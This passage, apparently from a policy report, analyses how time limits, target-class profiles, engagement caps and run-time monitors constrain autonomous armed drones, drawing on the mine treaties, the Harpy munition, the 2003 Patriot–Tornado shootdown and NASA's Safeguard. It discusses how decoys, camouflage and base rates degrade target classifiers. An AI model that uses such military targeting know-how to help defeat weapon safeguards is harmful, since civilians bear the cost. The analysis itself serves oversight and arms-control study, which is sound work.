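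The model fails when one event changes everything at once. If a ceasefire begins at 13:30, the formula still gives 86%, but the true figure is zero, and the aircraft have another 20 minutes of authority. The model also fails when it is used to combine the risks of several strikes. If four strikes each had an independent 14% chance of resting on outdated facts, all four would do so about once in 2,600 missions. But a ceasefire makes all four wrong together, so the risk of that happening is at least as high as the chance of an unannounced ceasefire.

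An evacuation is similar. It empties a town and fills the roads around it with vehicles within minutes. But commanders sometimes know of one beforehand. If they know it will start at 13:30, they should end the authority to use force before then, whatever the half-life.

The law does not set a length for mission timeouts. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites earlier work that treats it as an open question how long an assessment made before activation remains valid. He argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object attacked, so nobody can fully discharge it at activation. The ICRC, by contrast, expects the commander to discharge it before launch. A timeout matters on both views because a target profile cannot show that a ceasefire has begun, even if the software rechecks that an object is a radar.

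### Time limits in the law on mines

Long before drones, mines kept working after their users lost control of them. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, applies a last-contact clock to unanchored contact mines, which are forbidden unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. For mines that stay anchored, the parties promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time".

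A drifting mine in a two-knot current travels 3.7 km in an hour, so a one-hour limit is tight. A jet flying at 250 m/s covers 900 km in the same time, so the 1907 one-hour limit would give far less protection in a drone treaty.

The convention also had large gaps. States that did not yet own suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline, and the rules applied only if every country in the war was a party. The historical study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it concludes that the convention influenced customary law. The convention also effectively excludes modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. It is therefore a good precedent for the principle but little evidence that states at war will obey such a limit.

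The 1996 land-mine protocol sets more exact time limits. Its Technical Annex covers anti-personnel mines delivered by artillery or aircraft and those laid by hand outside marked areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be live after a month. If none of these self-destructs late, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them by day 120. That is realistic only if the two mechanisms fail for different reasons. A flat battery disables a mine even if its timer has broken, but a second timer of the same make might have the same fault as the first.

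States could defer these requirements for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. The rule is looser for other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-vehicle mines. They must have, "to the extent feasible", a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes them, and a backup that stops them working once they no longer serve their military purpose. A mine cannot detect when that happens, so somebody has to estimate it before delivery.

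The order in the example has a deadline but no permitted failure rate. If the cut-off at 13:50 failed in 10% of aircraft, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of the four could still attack afterwards. At one failure in 1,000, the chance would be 0.4%. A timeout for drones should therefore have a required reliability, as the timeout for mines does.

The weapons that stay active longest tend to be hard to communicate with. The ICRC (2016) gives the example of encapsulated torpedoes, which can wait underwater for long periods and then attack autonomously. It notes that communicating with underwater weapons to deactivate them is particularly difficult.

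### Clocks and fences compared

A drone can enforce a time limit without knowing its position. An ordinary quartz oscillator with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 0.05 seconds in 40 minutes, while the inertial navigation system in the earlier example drifts by 1.2 km. A time limit is also easier to test than a fence, because the software only compares two numbers. Testers can check it one second before 13:50, at 13:50 and one second after, whereas a fence needs tests for every edge and corner, and for a range of speeds, headings and position errors.

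Most of the likely mistakes come from how people set the clock. If the commander writes 13:50 in a time zone three hours ahead of Universal Time and a technician loads it as Universal Time, the authority lasts three hours too long. A countdown of 40 minutes from entry avoids this, but it ends later if the aircraft are late. Aircraft that enter at 13:25 could attack until 14:05, after the transports have begun to cross. The order should set both a countdown and a fixed time, and the authority should end at whichever comes first.

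The software also has to keep the right time during the mission. Many drones take the time from satellite signals, so a false signal could set the clock back. An internal counter that starts before launch and never runs backwards prevents this. The software must keep the expiry time through a restart, or a computer that reboots at 13:30 might start a new 40-minute period.

But a time limit does little to restrict what the jet does before time runs out. In 40 minutes it can fly 600 km in any direction, so it can reach anywhere in an area of 1.1 million square kilometres, almost twice the size of Ukraine. It could also fire all its missiles at the wrong vehicles in the first five minutes. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the original US rule on autonomous weapons limited only time, and the Department of Defense added a geographic limit in 2023.

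### When time runs out in mid-attack

Suppose an aircraft releases a missile at 13:49:45 and the missile hits the radar 30 seconds later, at 13:50:15. As with the boundary, it matters whether the time limit applies to the release or to the impact.

US policy favours applying the time limit to the moment of impact. If a system cannot complete an engagement in the intended time, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires it to terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. CNAS (2021) describes an engagement as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack on the target. An aircraft out of contact with its operator cannot obtain input, so under the directive it must terminate the engagement.

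A buffer again avoids most of the problem. With a 30-second flight and a 10-second margin, the last permitted release is at 13:49:20. This buffer uses less than 2% of the 40 minutes, whereas the buffer for moving trucks removed 13% of the engagement area.

A loitering munition can still run late, for instance if it has to circle again because a truck has turned. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as letting the operator abort a strike if conditions change. If the munition is out of contact, its software has to abort when time runs out. But in the last few seconds, aborting may send the munition into something that nobody has assessed. One solution is to set the cut-off three seconds before 13:50 and let the munition continue if it is then less than three seconds from impact, so that even these attacks end by 13:50.

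There should also be a rule for missiles that miss. The 1907 convention forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark. An equivalent rule would require a missile to destroy itself after a miss and not search for another radar.

The importance of the extra 15 seconds depends on why the commander chose 13:50. If he chose it because his information was going out of date, they lower the probability that it is still accurate by only about 0.1 percentage points, but if he chose it because a ceasefire starts then, a strike at 13:50:15 violates the ceasefire.

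### When time runs out before a useful attack

At 13:52 an aircraft on its way out detects a radar well inside the engagement area. The radar has just started transmitting and could guide missiles at the transports, which are eight minutes away. Attacking the radar would be lawful, protect the crews, and meet every limit except the one on time.

Under the staleness model, the probability that the picture is still accurate has fallen only from 73% to 72% in the last two minutes, which gives little reason to hold back. A pilot in the same position could ask his commander for permission and would probably get it.

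The software cannot check with the commander, and it has no information about why the authority ends at 13:50. The commander may have chosen that time because friendly helicopters enter the area then, or because another unit takes over the attack. If the software could extend its own authority for a valuable target, the commander could not rule out a strike at 14:10. The aircraft therefore must not attack the radar, even though the transports may be shot down as a result.

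The commander can reduce this risk by writing the exception into the order before launch. The aircraft might have authority against any mobile air-defense radar until 13:50, and until 14:05 only against one that is transmitting. This is still a hard limit. But he then has to assess another 15 minutes, by the end of which his picture has only a 65% chance of still being accurate, and keep the area clear of friendly helicopters for that long. The extension also covers only the emergencies he thought of, so it does not help if the threat at 13:52 is a missile launcher that works without radar.

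## Limits on target class

The order lets the four aircraft attack only mobile air-defense radars. Whatever the time of day, they may not attack a missile launcher that works without radar, or any bus, tractor or house in the 600 square kilometres. This limit protects those objects only if the software can tell them from a radar. An aircraft can get the time from a clock and calculate its position, but no instrument measures whether an object is an air-defense radar. The software has to infer that from sensor data, and some of its inferences will be wrong.

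### From a class to a profile

The commander of the four aircraft chooses a kind of object to attack, so somebody has to describe that kind by features a sensor can detect. A gunner firing a shell needs no such description, because the gunner chooses a place and a time. *Target profiles* (2019) calls this the difference between applying force to a "what" and to a "where and when". The paper is by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on reviewing new weapons.

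Many older weapons select targets using only one or two measurements. Land mines use weight, some anti-tank munitions use heat and shape, and some torpedoes use sound. A common anti-personnel mine goes off when anything heavier than about 10 kg presses on it. It is meant for soldiers, but most children, sheep and vehicles are also heavy enough to set it off. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kg excludes nearly everyone on foot but cannot distinguish a military truck from a civilian one.

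For a mobile air-defense radar, engineers have more to choose from:

| Pattern | What the sensor looks for | Radars it misses | Other objects it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Frequency, pulse length and antenna rotation | Radars that are switched off | Decoy transmitters, civilian radars on similar frequencies |
| Shape | A large antenna on a truck | Radars with a folded antenna or under netting | Weather radars, satellite trucks |
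| Heat | A running engine and generator | Radars that have cooled down | Any truck with a generator |
| Movement | A truck that leaves the road and stops | Radars that never move | Farm and construction vehicles |
| Trained classifier | Whatever separated radars from other objects in its examples | Models missing from the examples | Objects that may look nothing like a radar to a human |

A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples, such as thousands of images of radars and other vehicles. It gives each new object a score, perhaps between 0 and 1. Engineers set a confidence threshold, say 0.9, and the software treats any object that scores above it as a radar.

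Requiring an object to match several patterns narrows the target profile. If three independent tests each pass 90% of target radars and 10% of other objects, all three together pass only 73% of the radars and one in 1,000 of the other objects. But the tests are rarely independent. A truck-mounted weather radar also has an antenna and a generator and parks in fields, so it could pass the tests for shape, heat and movement together.

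Article 36 says a target profile is always an approximation of intent. A narrow profile may reject real targets whose sensor data are slightly off, while a crude one needs stricter control over where the weapon operates. The group expects commanders to know everything that can trigger an attack, including objects nobody means to hit, though it doesn't expect them to know the sensor values. If testers try a heat profile only on armoured vehicles and then tell the commander that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles, the commander still doesn't know whether it would also attack a delivery van.

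Such testing is hardest with trained classifiers. There may be no way to tell which features trigger recognition, and an object can fool the software without looking like a target to a human. Moyes (2019) proposes prohibiting systems whose machine-learned profiles prevent commanders from knowing what triggers them. Article 36 would also ban systems that change their own profiles after activation, because the weapon would then apply conditions the commander had not approved. People could still change a profile between missions if they had approved the new one for that weapon and the commander understood it.

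### The Harpy and radar emissions

The Harpy is the best-known weapon with a target class close to the one in the example. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes how it flies to a loitering area, searches for radio frequencies that people specified beforehand, and attacks the source of a match. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises on its product page that users can launch the Harpy without knowing where the target is.

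Emissions make a relatively good target profile because an ordinary truck or bus does not transmit like a radar. Engineers can also write down the frequencies, inspect the list and test it with a transmitter, so a Harpy-type profile is much easier to explain to a commander than a trained classifier is.

However, the profile describes only a signal, not the vehicle and military role specified in the order. A crew can escape by switching off the radar, but then they cannot use it to guide missiles at the transports. A decoy transmitter could draw the munition away. The signal also does not show who owns the radar or whether a family is sheltering beside it. If the enemy has captured a radar of a model the commander's own side also uses, the frequencies alone may not be enough to tell the two sides' radars apart.

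The Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese munition that resembles the Harpy, can reportedly abort its attack and resume circling if the radar switches off. The Mini Harpy has both a radio seeker and a camera. Watts and Bode cite a report that it can attack transmitting targets autonomously but needs a human to guide it against silent ones. A weapon that works this way could attack only transmitting radars when out of contact with its operator.

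It is less clear how well the Harpy's profile works in combat. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success" but gives no rate of hits or mistaken attacks. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether armed forces have ever used systems such as the Harpy in autonomous mode. The Harpy is good evidence that a state can build and sell a munition limited to a target class, but little evidence of how often such a munition attacks the wrong object.

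### Facts that sensors do not register

A profile that picks out the right kind of object can still lead to an unlawful attack, because the object's legal status may depend on facts outside the profile. The ICRC gives the examples of a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The hotel is a military objective because of its use, and the bridge because of its intended use, which lawyers call its purpose. If the troops leave or the enemy changes its plans, the hotel or bridge may no longer be a military objective, but it looks the same to a sensor.

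Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object legally, and singling out the individual object. With a target class, people can do most of the legal classification before launch, but the software singles out the object afterwards. This division of work is best suited to a class in which every object has the same legal status and keeps it throughout the mission. A class is riskier in this respect than specific targets an operator has already selected, such as three radars on one road.

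A possible remedy is to add exceptions, so that the software attacks a vehicle that fits the profile unless it detects a red cross or an ambulance nearby. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that attackers should treat things as civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A list of exceptions protects only what the sensors recognise, so it would not protect a farmer's tractor that carries no emblem. The group also worries about the status of the red cross if people learn that displaying it stops certain weapons.

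Exceptions can still be useful, although these are good reasons not to rely on them. If the aircraft must already meet every other limit, a rule that also blocks attacks near a recognised ambulance can only prevent strikes. However, a commander who knows about the rule may accept a more crowded area than he otherwise would.

### Military objectives by nature

The ICRC proposes restricting target objects to those that are military objectives by nature, because a tank usually remains a military objective from the weapon's activation to impact, whereas a bus is one only while it carries troops.

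Tanks, warships and military radars also tend to be easier to recognise. The ICRC compares a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine with one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the submarine profile, but a truck full of fleeing civilians could easily match the truck profile.

The radars in the example meet this restriction, but the class "vehicles supporting the air-defense system" would not, because it includes fuel trucks that may belong to a civilian firm. Excluding these trucks is a military disadvantage, because destroying them might shut down the radars for days, and a crewed aircraft could lawfully attack one while it was delivering fuel to a battery.

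The restriction reduces the risk but does not remove it. Even a military radar is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances, and destroying one that the commander's own troops captured ten minutes ago offers none. The ICRC accepts advance classification of such objects only "to some extent". The restriction also limits only the class that people choose, not what the software hits. A truck-mounted weather radar remains civilian even if the classifier gives it a score of 0.97 as a military radar.

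### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. A person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on intent. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he plans to sell them for his own gain, he remains protected from attack. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he may be directly participating in hostilities and lose his protection while he does so. A sensor would register the same thing in both cases.

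Surrender is similarly hard to recognise, because a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands may move much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Engineers also have no agreed signal of surrender to program. Belgium and France are among the states that regard a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may be unable to signal at all. The ICRC warns that large numbers of weapons unable to recognise these situations could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

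Article 36 also supports a ban, in a paper by Maya Brehm. She argues that detecting a firearm would not justify an attack, even if the software also considered clothing, gestures, height and location. She is also concerned about bias, since a profile could treat men of military age as fighters. Her deeper objection is that even a weapon that killed only lawful targets would reduce people to data points, and nobody would have considered the individual before it killed him.

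There are three main arguments against a ban:

- **Existing law already covers the problem.** Soldiers may attack enemy combatants, and the law already protects civilians, the wounded and those who surrender. On this view, a state should have to obey those rules with any weapon, and a ban would also prohibit uses that comply with them.
- **Commanders can clear the area.** If no civilians can enter a fenced military zone, the weapon does not have to distinguish them from soldiers.
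- **Software may improve.** A future system might recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier does, and a permanent ban would prevent its use.

Brehm replies that clearing an area shifts the burden onto anyone found inside it to show that they are not a target, and that hopes for better software are no basis for today's rules. Her reply on clearing is strong where people have nowhere else to go, but weaker for a fenced ammunition depot, where the more serious difficulty is that an enemy soldier may surrender inside the fence. Her reply on software is less convincing as an argument for a permanent ban, but it supports banning the weapons until someone can demonstrate that they recognise surrender.

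The argument from existing law is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that a commander can apply the law before launch to people he has not seen. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which he could do so without a significant risk of violations. The argument's strength depends largely on whether that judgment also holds in unusual cases, such as an island occupied only by a garrison.

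A ban on targeting people would not protect everyone the weapons could kill. The crew of the radar truck would die in an attack that complies with both ICRC proposals, and the software would probably not detect that they had climbed out and raised their hands. In a 2019 paper that Brehm discusses, the German army wanted to limit a ban to lethal anti-personnel systems. Brehm considers that too narrow because many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, even if those weapons are sometimes justifiable.

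The ICRC says its ban reflects present practice, in which armed forces use autonomous weapons against objects, and that states should agree on it before anti-personnel versions exist. There may be little time for that, because 13 of the 24 loitering munitions in the catalogue by Watts and Bode are anti-personnel systems, and only three are anti-radar systems like the Harpy. Most of them still need a human to approve each strike, according to their makers, but removing that approval could be a smaller step than building a new weapon. In August 2026, the ICRC asked the UN expert group on autonomous weapons to add the ban and the restriction to military objectives by nature to its draft.

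### Why the limit is statistical

Suppose the engagement area contains five target radars and 30 look-alikes, such as weather radars, satellite trucks and cranes. The classifier recognises 90% of target radars and mistakes 2% of look-alikes for targets. These figures, like all the error rates below, are invented.

On average, the software identifies 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 radars correctly and 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 look-alikes wrongly. Of the objects it identifies as radars, 4.5 out of 5.1, or 88%, really are radars. In general, the share is

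*dn* / (*dn* + *fm*)

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, *n* is the number of real radars and *m* is the number of look-alikes.

If four of the five radars have left, the classifier still has a 90% chance of recognising the one that remains and still mistakes 2% of the look-alikes for radars. On average it makes 0.9 correct identifications for every 0.6 wrong ones, so only 60% of its identifications are correct. If all five have left, every identification is wrong, and there is a 45% chance that the software makes at least one. The classifier works equally well in all these cases, but its identifications become less reliable as the base rate falls, which is the share of real radars among the objects it examines.

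This makes test results easy to misread. In a test with equal numbers of radars and look-alikes, the same classifier would be right 98% of the time. A commander who heard "98%" might approve a mission on which two of every five identifications are wrong. The score the classifier gives each object has the same weakness, because it usually reflects the mix of examples in training rather than the mix in the engagement area. To calculate the share of identifications likely to be correct in that area, the commander needs an estimate from scouts of how many radars and look-alikes are there.

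Article 36 makes a similar point about a weapon that identifies vehicles by the heat of their engines. If it makes a single strike, the probability of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. The weapon will usually encounter more civilian vehicles if it searches a larger area or searches for longer.

A limit on target class is harder to verify than a geographic fence. If the software has the correct position, it can determine with certainty whether an aircraft is inside a polygon, and a buffer can cover a known position error. But correct sensor data are not enough to establish whether an object is an air-defense radar, because two different objects can produce the same data. A separate program can check that the classifier's score is above 0.9, but it cannot confirm from the score that the object is a radar.

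The closest thing to a buffer is a higher threshold:

| Threshold | Detection | False alarms | Real radars missed, of five | Correct with five radars | Correct with one radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 8% | 0.15 | 67% | 29% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 97% | 89% |

The high threshold avoids most wrong attacks, but it leaves an average of 1.5 radars able to guide missiles at the transports. Someone has to choose between these risks before launch. An engineer who sets the threshold at the factory makes that choice without knowing about the transports or the civilian traffic, so the commander's order should state the threshold as well as the target class.

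Proving a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of testing. To be right 95% of the time when only one real radar is present, a classifier that detects 90% of real radars can mistake no more than about one look-alike in 630 for a real one. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to try it on about 1,900 look-alikes without a mistake. The look-alikes must be independent, so repeated photographs of the same weather radar would not count as separate tests.

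### Weather, camouflage and decoys

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. According to the ICRC, an autonomous weapon's performance depends on how well the target profile is designed, how accurate the sensor and the strike are, and how reliable the software is. All of these are more likely to fail in war than in peacetime, because the enemy tries to deceive the weapon.

The consequences vary with the kind of change. The table uses the medium threshold, with five real radars and 30 look-alikes:

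| Condition | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 4.5 | 0.6 | 88% |
| Netting cuts detection to 50% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 81% |
| Snow or unfamiliar terrain raises false alarms to 10% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Enemy adds ten decoys, each with an 80% chance of fooling the software | 4.5 | 8.6 | 34% |
| Netting and decoys together | 2.5 | 8.6 | 23% |

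Camouflage mainly reduces the number of targets the attacker finds, while unfamiliar terrain endangers civilians, because the extra false alarms are ordinary vehicles. Decoys worsen the figures most. Hitting one in an empty field harms nobody, but it uses up an engagement. If the aircraft attack four objects picked at random from those they identify as radars, they hit on average about 3.5 real radars without decoys and 1.4 with them.

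Real figures for fielded weapons are hard to find. Watts and Bode compiled their catalogue from brochures, press releases and media reports, and they warn that public information on the technical design of these munitions has gaps. A commander should therefore ask for detection and false-alarm rates measured in the season and terrain of the mission, with the decoys the enemy is known to use, because a single accuracy figure would not fill in even the first row of the table.

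### The Patriot and the Tornado

At the start of the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft and killed two airmen, partly because the system's target profile was too broad. Patriot is a ground-based air-defense system, not a drone, and humans decided to fire. But its computer classified objects by profile, and the crew had only limited contact with headquarters.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic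 query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet.

The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing reply. Its criteria were "very broad" because the programmers had based them on the many missile models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

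Only an identification reply from the Tornado could have overruled the flight profile, and none came. The board concluded that the aircraft's identification system had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the crew did not know about. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The lack of a reply therefore showed only that the exchange had failed, but under the profile it counted as a sign of a hostile missile.

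Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed the wide criteria among several factors. These accounts are compatible, because a working transponder would have prevented the attack and tighter criteria might have. But only the British findings explain why a failed transponder was enough to make the aircraft a target.

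Base rates may also have contributed. If 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy anti-radiation missile approached a battery during a campaign, then with 90% detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, slightly more than half of all alarms would be triggered by friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew had been trained to recognise generic threats, react quickly and trust the system, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

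Human approval did not correct the profile, because the crew had little information beyond what the computer had already used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The four aircraft in the example have no relay, so any information that could contradict the profile has to be on board before they enter the area.

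The board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew that believes a missile is seconds away cannot wait long, but aircraft searching for radars usually can. Their software could require an object to match the target profile for 20 seconds before an attack. This would filter out brief resemblances, such as a crane swinging past a truck, but not a parked weather radar, whose appearance does not change.

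## How the limits combine and how software enforces them

A parked weather radar that the classifier mistakes for a military one is in danger only if it stands inside the engagement area, an aircraft examines it before 13:50, and that aircraft has an engagement left. The limits in the order act as one condition:

attack permitted = position ∧ time ∧ class ∧ count

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failed check blocks the attack, however good the other results are. The drone may not attack a vehicle that scores 0.99 on the classifier but stands 50 metres outside the boundary, just as it may not attack a tractor.

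All four checks have to refer to the same object at the same moment. If the software confirms the position of a truck moving at 40 km/h and then spends 20 seconds classifying it, the truck will have travelled 222 metres. The software should therefore repeat every check just before release. Each extra check also wrongly blocks some permissible attacks. If each of the four independently blocks 5% of them, together they block about 19%.

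### The risk over a whole mission

A false-alarm rate gives the risk for one object. To get the risk for the mission, the commander also needs the number of look-alikes that the aircraft will examine, which depends on the limits in space and time:

*N* = *ρA* + *λt*

Here *ρ* is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre at the start, *A* is the area, *λ* is the number that enter per hour, and *t* is the time in hours. With a false-alarm rate *f*, the expected number of wrong engagements is *fN*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The table uses the earlier invented figures of 30 look-alikes in 600 square kilometres and a 2% false-alarm rate, plus an invented 15 arrivals per hour.

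| Search | Look-alikes | Expected wrong engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area, no arrivals | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Quarter of the area, no arrivals | 7.5 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Full area, arrivals, 40 minutes | 40 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Full area, arrivals, 20 minutes | 35 | 0.7 | 51% |
| Full area, arrivals, 40 minutes, high threshold (0.3% false alarms) | 40 | 0.12 | 11% |

Halving the time barely helps, because 30 of the look-alikes are already there when the aircraft arrive, and another 30 would take two hours to appear. A smaller area therefore helps more in a 40-minute attack, while time matters more for a munition that loiters for six hours. The high threshold works best, but the aircraft miss more real radars with it.

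A smaller area helps slightly less when vehicles are moving, because they enter across the boundary. A 10 by 15 km rectangle has a quarter of the full area but half the perimeter. If arrivals depend on boundary length, about five vehicles enter the rectangle in 40 minutes, which gives 0.25 expected wrong engagements and a 22% chance of at least one.

These figures hold if the aircraft examine every look-alike exactly once, the classifier's errors are independent, and the aircraft never reach the cap. The first condition is realistic if each aircraft searches its own quarter of the area. If all four search the whole area, they examine the 30 look-alikes 120 times in total, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 45% to 91% if the errors are still independent. If 20 minutes is too short to search the whole area, the risk is lower than in the table, but the aircraft find fewer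 radars.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because all four aircraft run the same classifier. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on safety monitors for autonomous vehicles, notes that duplicating a system leaves it vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. Suppose all 30 look-alikes are the same model of weather radar, and the software has a 2% chance of misidentifying that model. The expected number of wrong engagements is still 0.6, but the chance of at least one falls from 45% to 2%, and in that case the software misidentifies all 30.

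Most real cases fall between these two. A shared classifier also makes confirmation by a second aircraft nearly useless. Requiring two aircraft to agree on a target would cut a 2% false-alarm rate to 0.04% if their errors were independent, but the rate stays close to 2% if both run the same software and view the object from a similar angle.

### What the cap adds

If the software misidentifies all 30 weather radars, the cap stops the aircraft after four attacks. The cap rarely has any effect when errors are independent and no real radars are present, because more than four false alarms among the 30 would occur in only about one mission in 3,000. Attacks on real radars also count toward the cap. With five real radars in the area, the aircraft usually reach the cap, which lowers the expected number of mistaken attacks from 0.6 to about 0.5.

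The cap is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the scouts' estimates, the classifier's test results or the navigation. Even if all of those are wrong, the commander still knows there will be at most four attacks. He doesn't know how many people each attack might kill, so the cap cannot replace the other limits.

The counter should subtract an engagement when the weapon leaves the aircraft. If it did so only after a confirmed hit, an aircraft whose camera was blocked by smoke could keep attacking. Like the expiry time, the count has to survive a restart. The most reliable cap is the number of weapons the aircraft carries, because software cannot change it.

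### How a run-time monitor works

The software that plans routes and picks targets may contain learned components that nobody can test in every situation. Engineers can put a run-time monitor, a small program that they test separately, between this planner and the controls. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), such a mechanism must keep the vehicle within its constraints and should otherwise change the planner's commands as little as possible.

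The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one and switches to the simple one when necessary. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The airliner runs a complex controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

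ASTM, an American standards organisation, turned the approach into a civil standard called F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) has uncrewed aircraft particularly in mind. Its design works in these steps:

1. The planner, which ASTM calls the complex function, proposes an action. Nothing else in the design relies on the planner being right.
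2. An input manager checks the incoming data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares sensors with each other and with known models of how the aircraft behaves.
3. A safety monitor compares the result with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the boundary that the aircraft must never cross.
4. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the planner and connects a recovery function, such as a turn away from the fence.
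5. The monitor may return control once the planner's commands are acceptable again.

If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the monitor has failed. The gap between the threshold and the boundary has to be wide enough for the system to detect the problem, switch over and complete the maneuver, which is why the jet has a 4.5 km fence margin.

The monitor has to take over while the recovery maneuver would still work. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to check this. Engineers can calculate the safe combinations of position and speed in advance, or the monitor can simulate the maneuver repeatedly during the flight. Simulation works better for complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

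The guarantee also depends on the fallback controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace verifying this controller in advance. Engineers can therefore use a neural network as the fallback, although the checks themselves still have to be correct.

A monitor can enforce limits on weapons more easily than limits on flight. If the planner proposes an attack at 13:49:30, ten seconds after the last permitted release time, the monitor leaves the weapon locked. This fallback works at any speed and needs no room to maneuver. Until the missile leaves the aircraft, the monitor can also treat missing or contradictory data as a failed check. A jet approaching a fence keeps moving, so the monitor cannot keep it inside by doing nothing.

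Ancel (2024) describes a NASA monitor that checks for other hazards, including loss of navigation and loss of the command link. It ranks the available responses and can either change the autopilot's flight mode itself or leave the change to a pilot, though only the automatic option works when the drone is out of contact.

### NASA's Safeguard

Safeguard, NASA's geofence monitor for small drones, is a Simplex design that runs on separate hardware from the drone's autopilot. *Safeguard*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three nested boundaries. The hard boundary is the fence itself. The terminate boundary is set back from the fence by the greatest distance the drone could still travel after losing power, and the warning boundary is further inside. Both inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. Safeguard alerts the autopilot at the warning boundary. If the drone reaches the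 terminate boundary, Safeguard can cut power to the motors or open a parachute without involving the autopilot.

Safeguard checks whether the drone is inside the fence by counting edge crossings, as in the five steps for testing a position, and by calculating how many times the fence winds around the drone. The team verified the boundary calculations with formal methods, which prove properties of an algorithm mathematically. Through the proofs, they found awkward shapes that ordinary tests might have missed.

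NASA then flew Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at its Langley research center in Virginia:

- In one series, Safeguard had no control over the drone, which repeatedly crossed the fence so that the team could compare the alerts with its actual position. The team found no false alarms and no missed detections.
- In another test, the drone flew at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone above a road junction. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. It tried twice more, at lower speed, and got closer each time before the warning turned it back.
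- The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone ignored the warning. At the terminate boundary Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

To avoid wrecking drones, many of the tests used a landing instead of a power cut. NASA (2020) later reported terminating the flights of two vehicles to measure how they fell.

The simulated autopilot failure is the most relevant result for an armed drone, because the monitor still worked after the autopilot had failed. But 8 m/s is about a thirtieth of the speed of the jet in the example, and the team was still working on how to account for wind. Safeguard's second source of position was a network of small ground transmitters, which nobody could install around enemy radars. Without it, Safeguard would depend on satellite navigation alone, and a false signal would give it a wrong position as easily as it would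 the autopilot.

### What a monitor can verify

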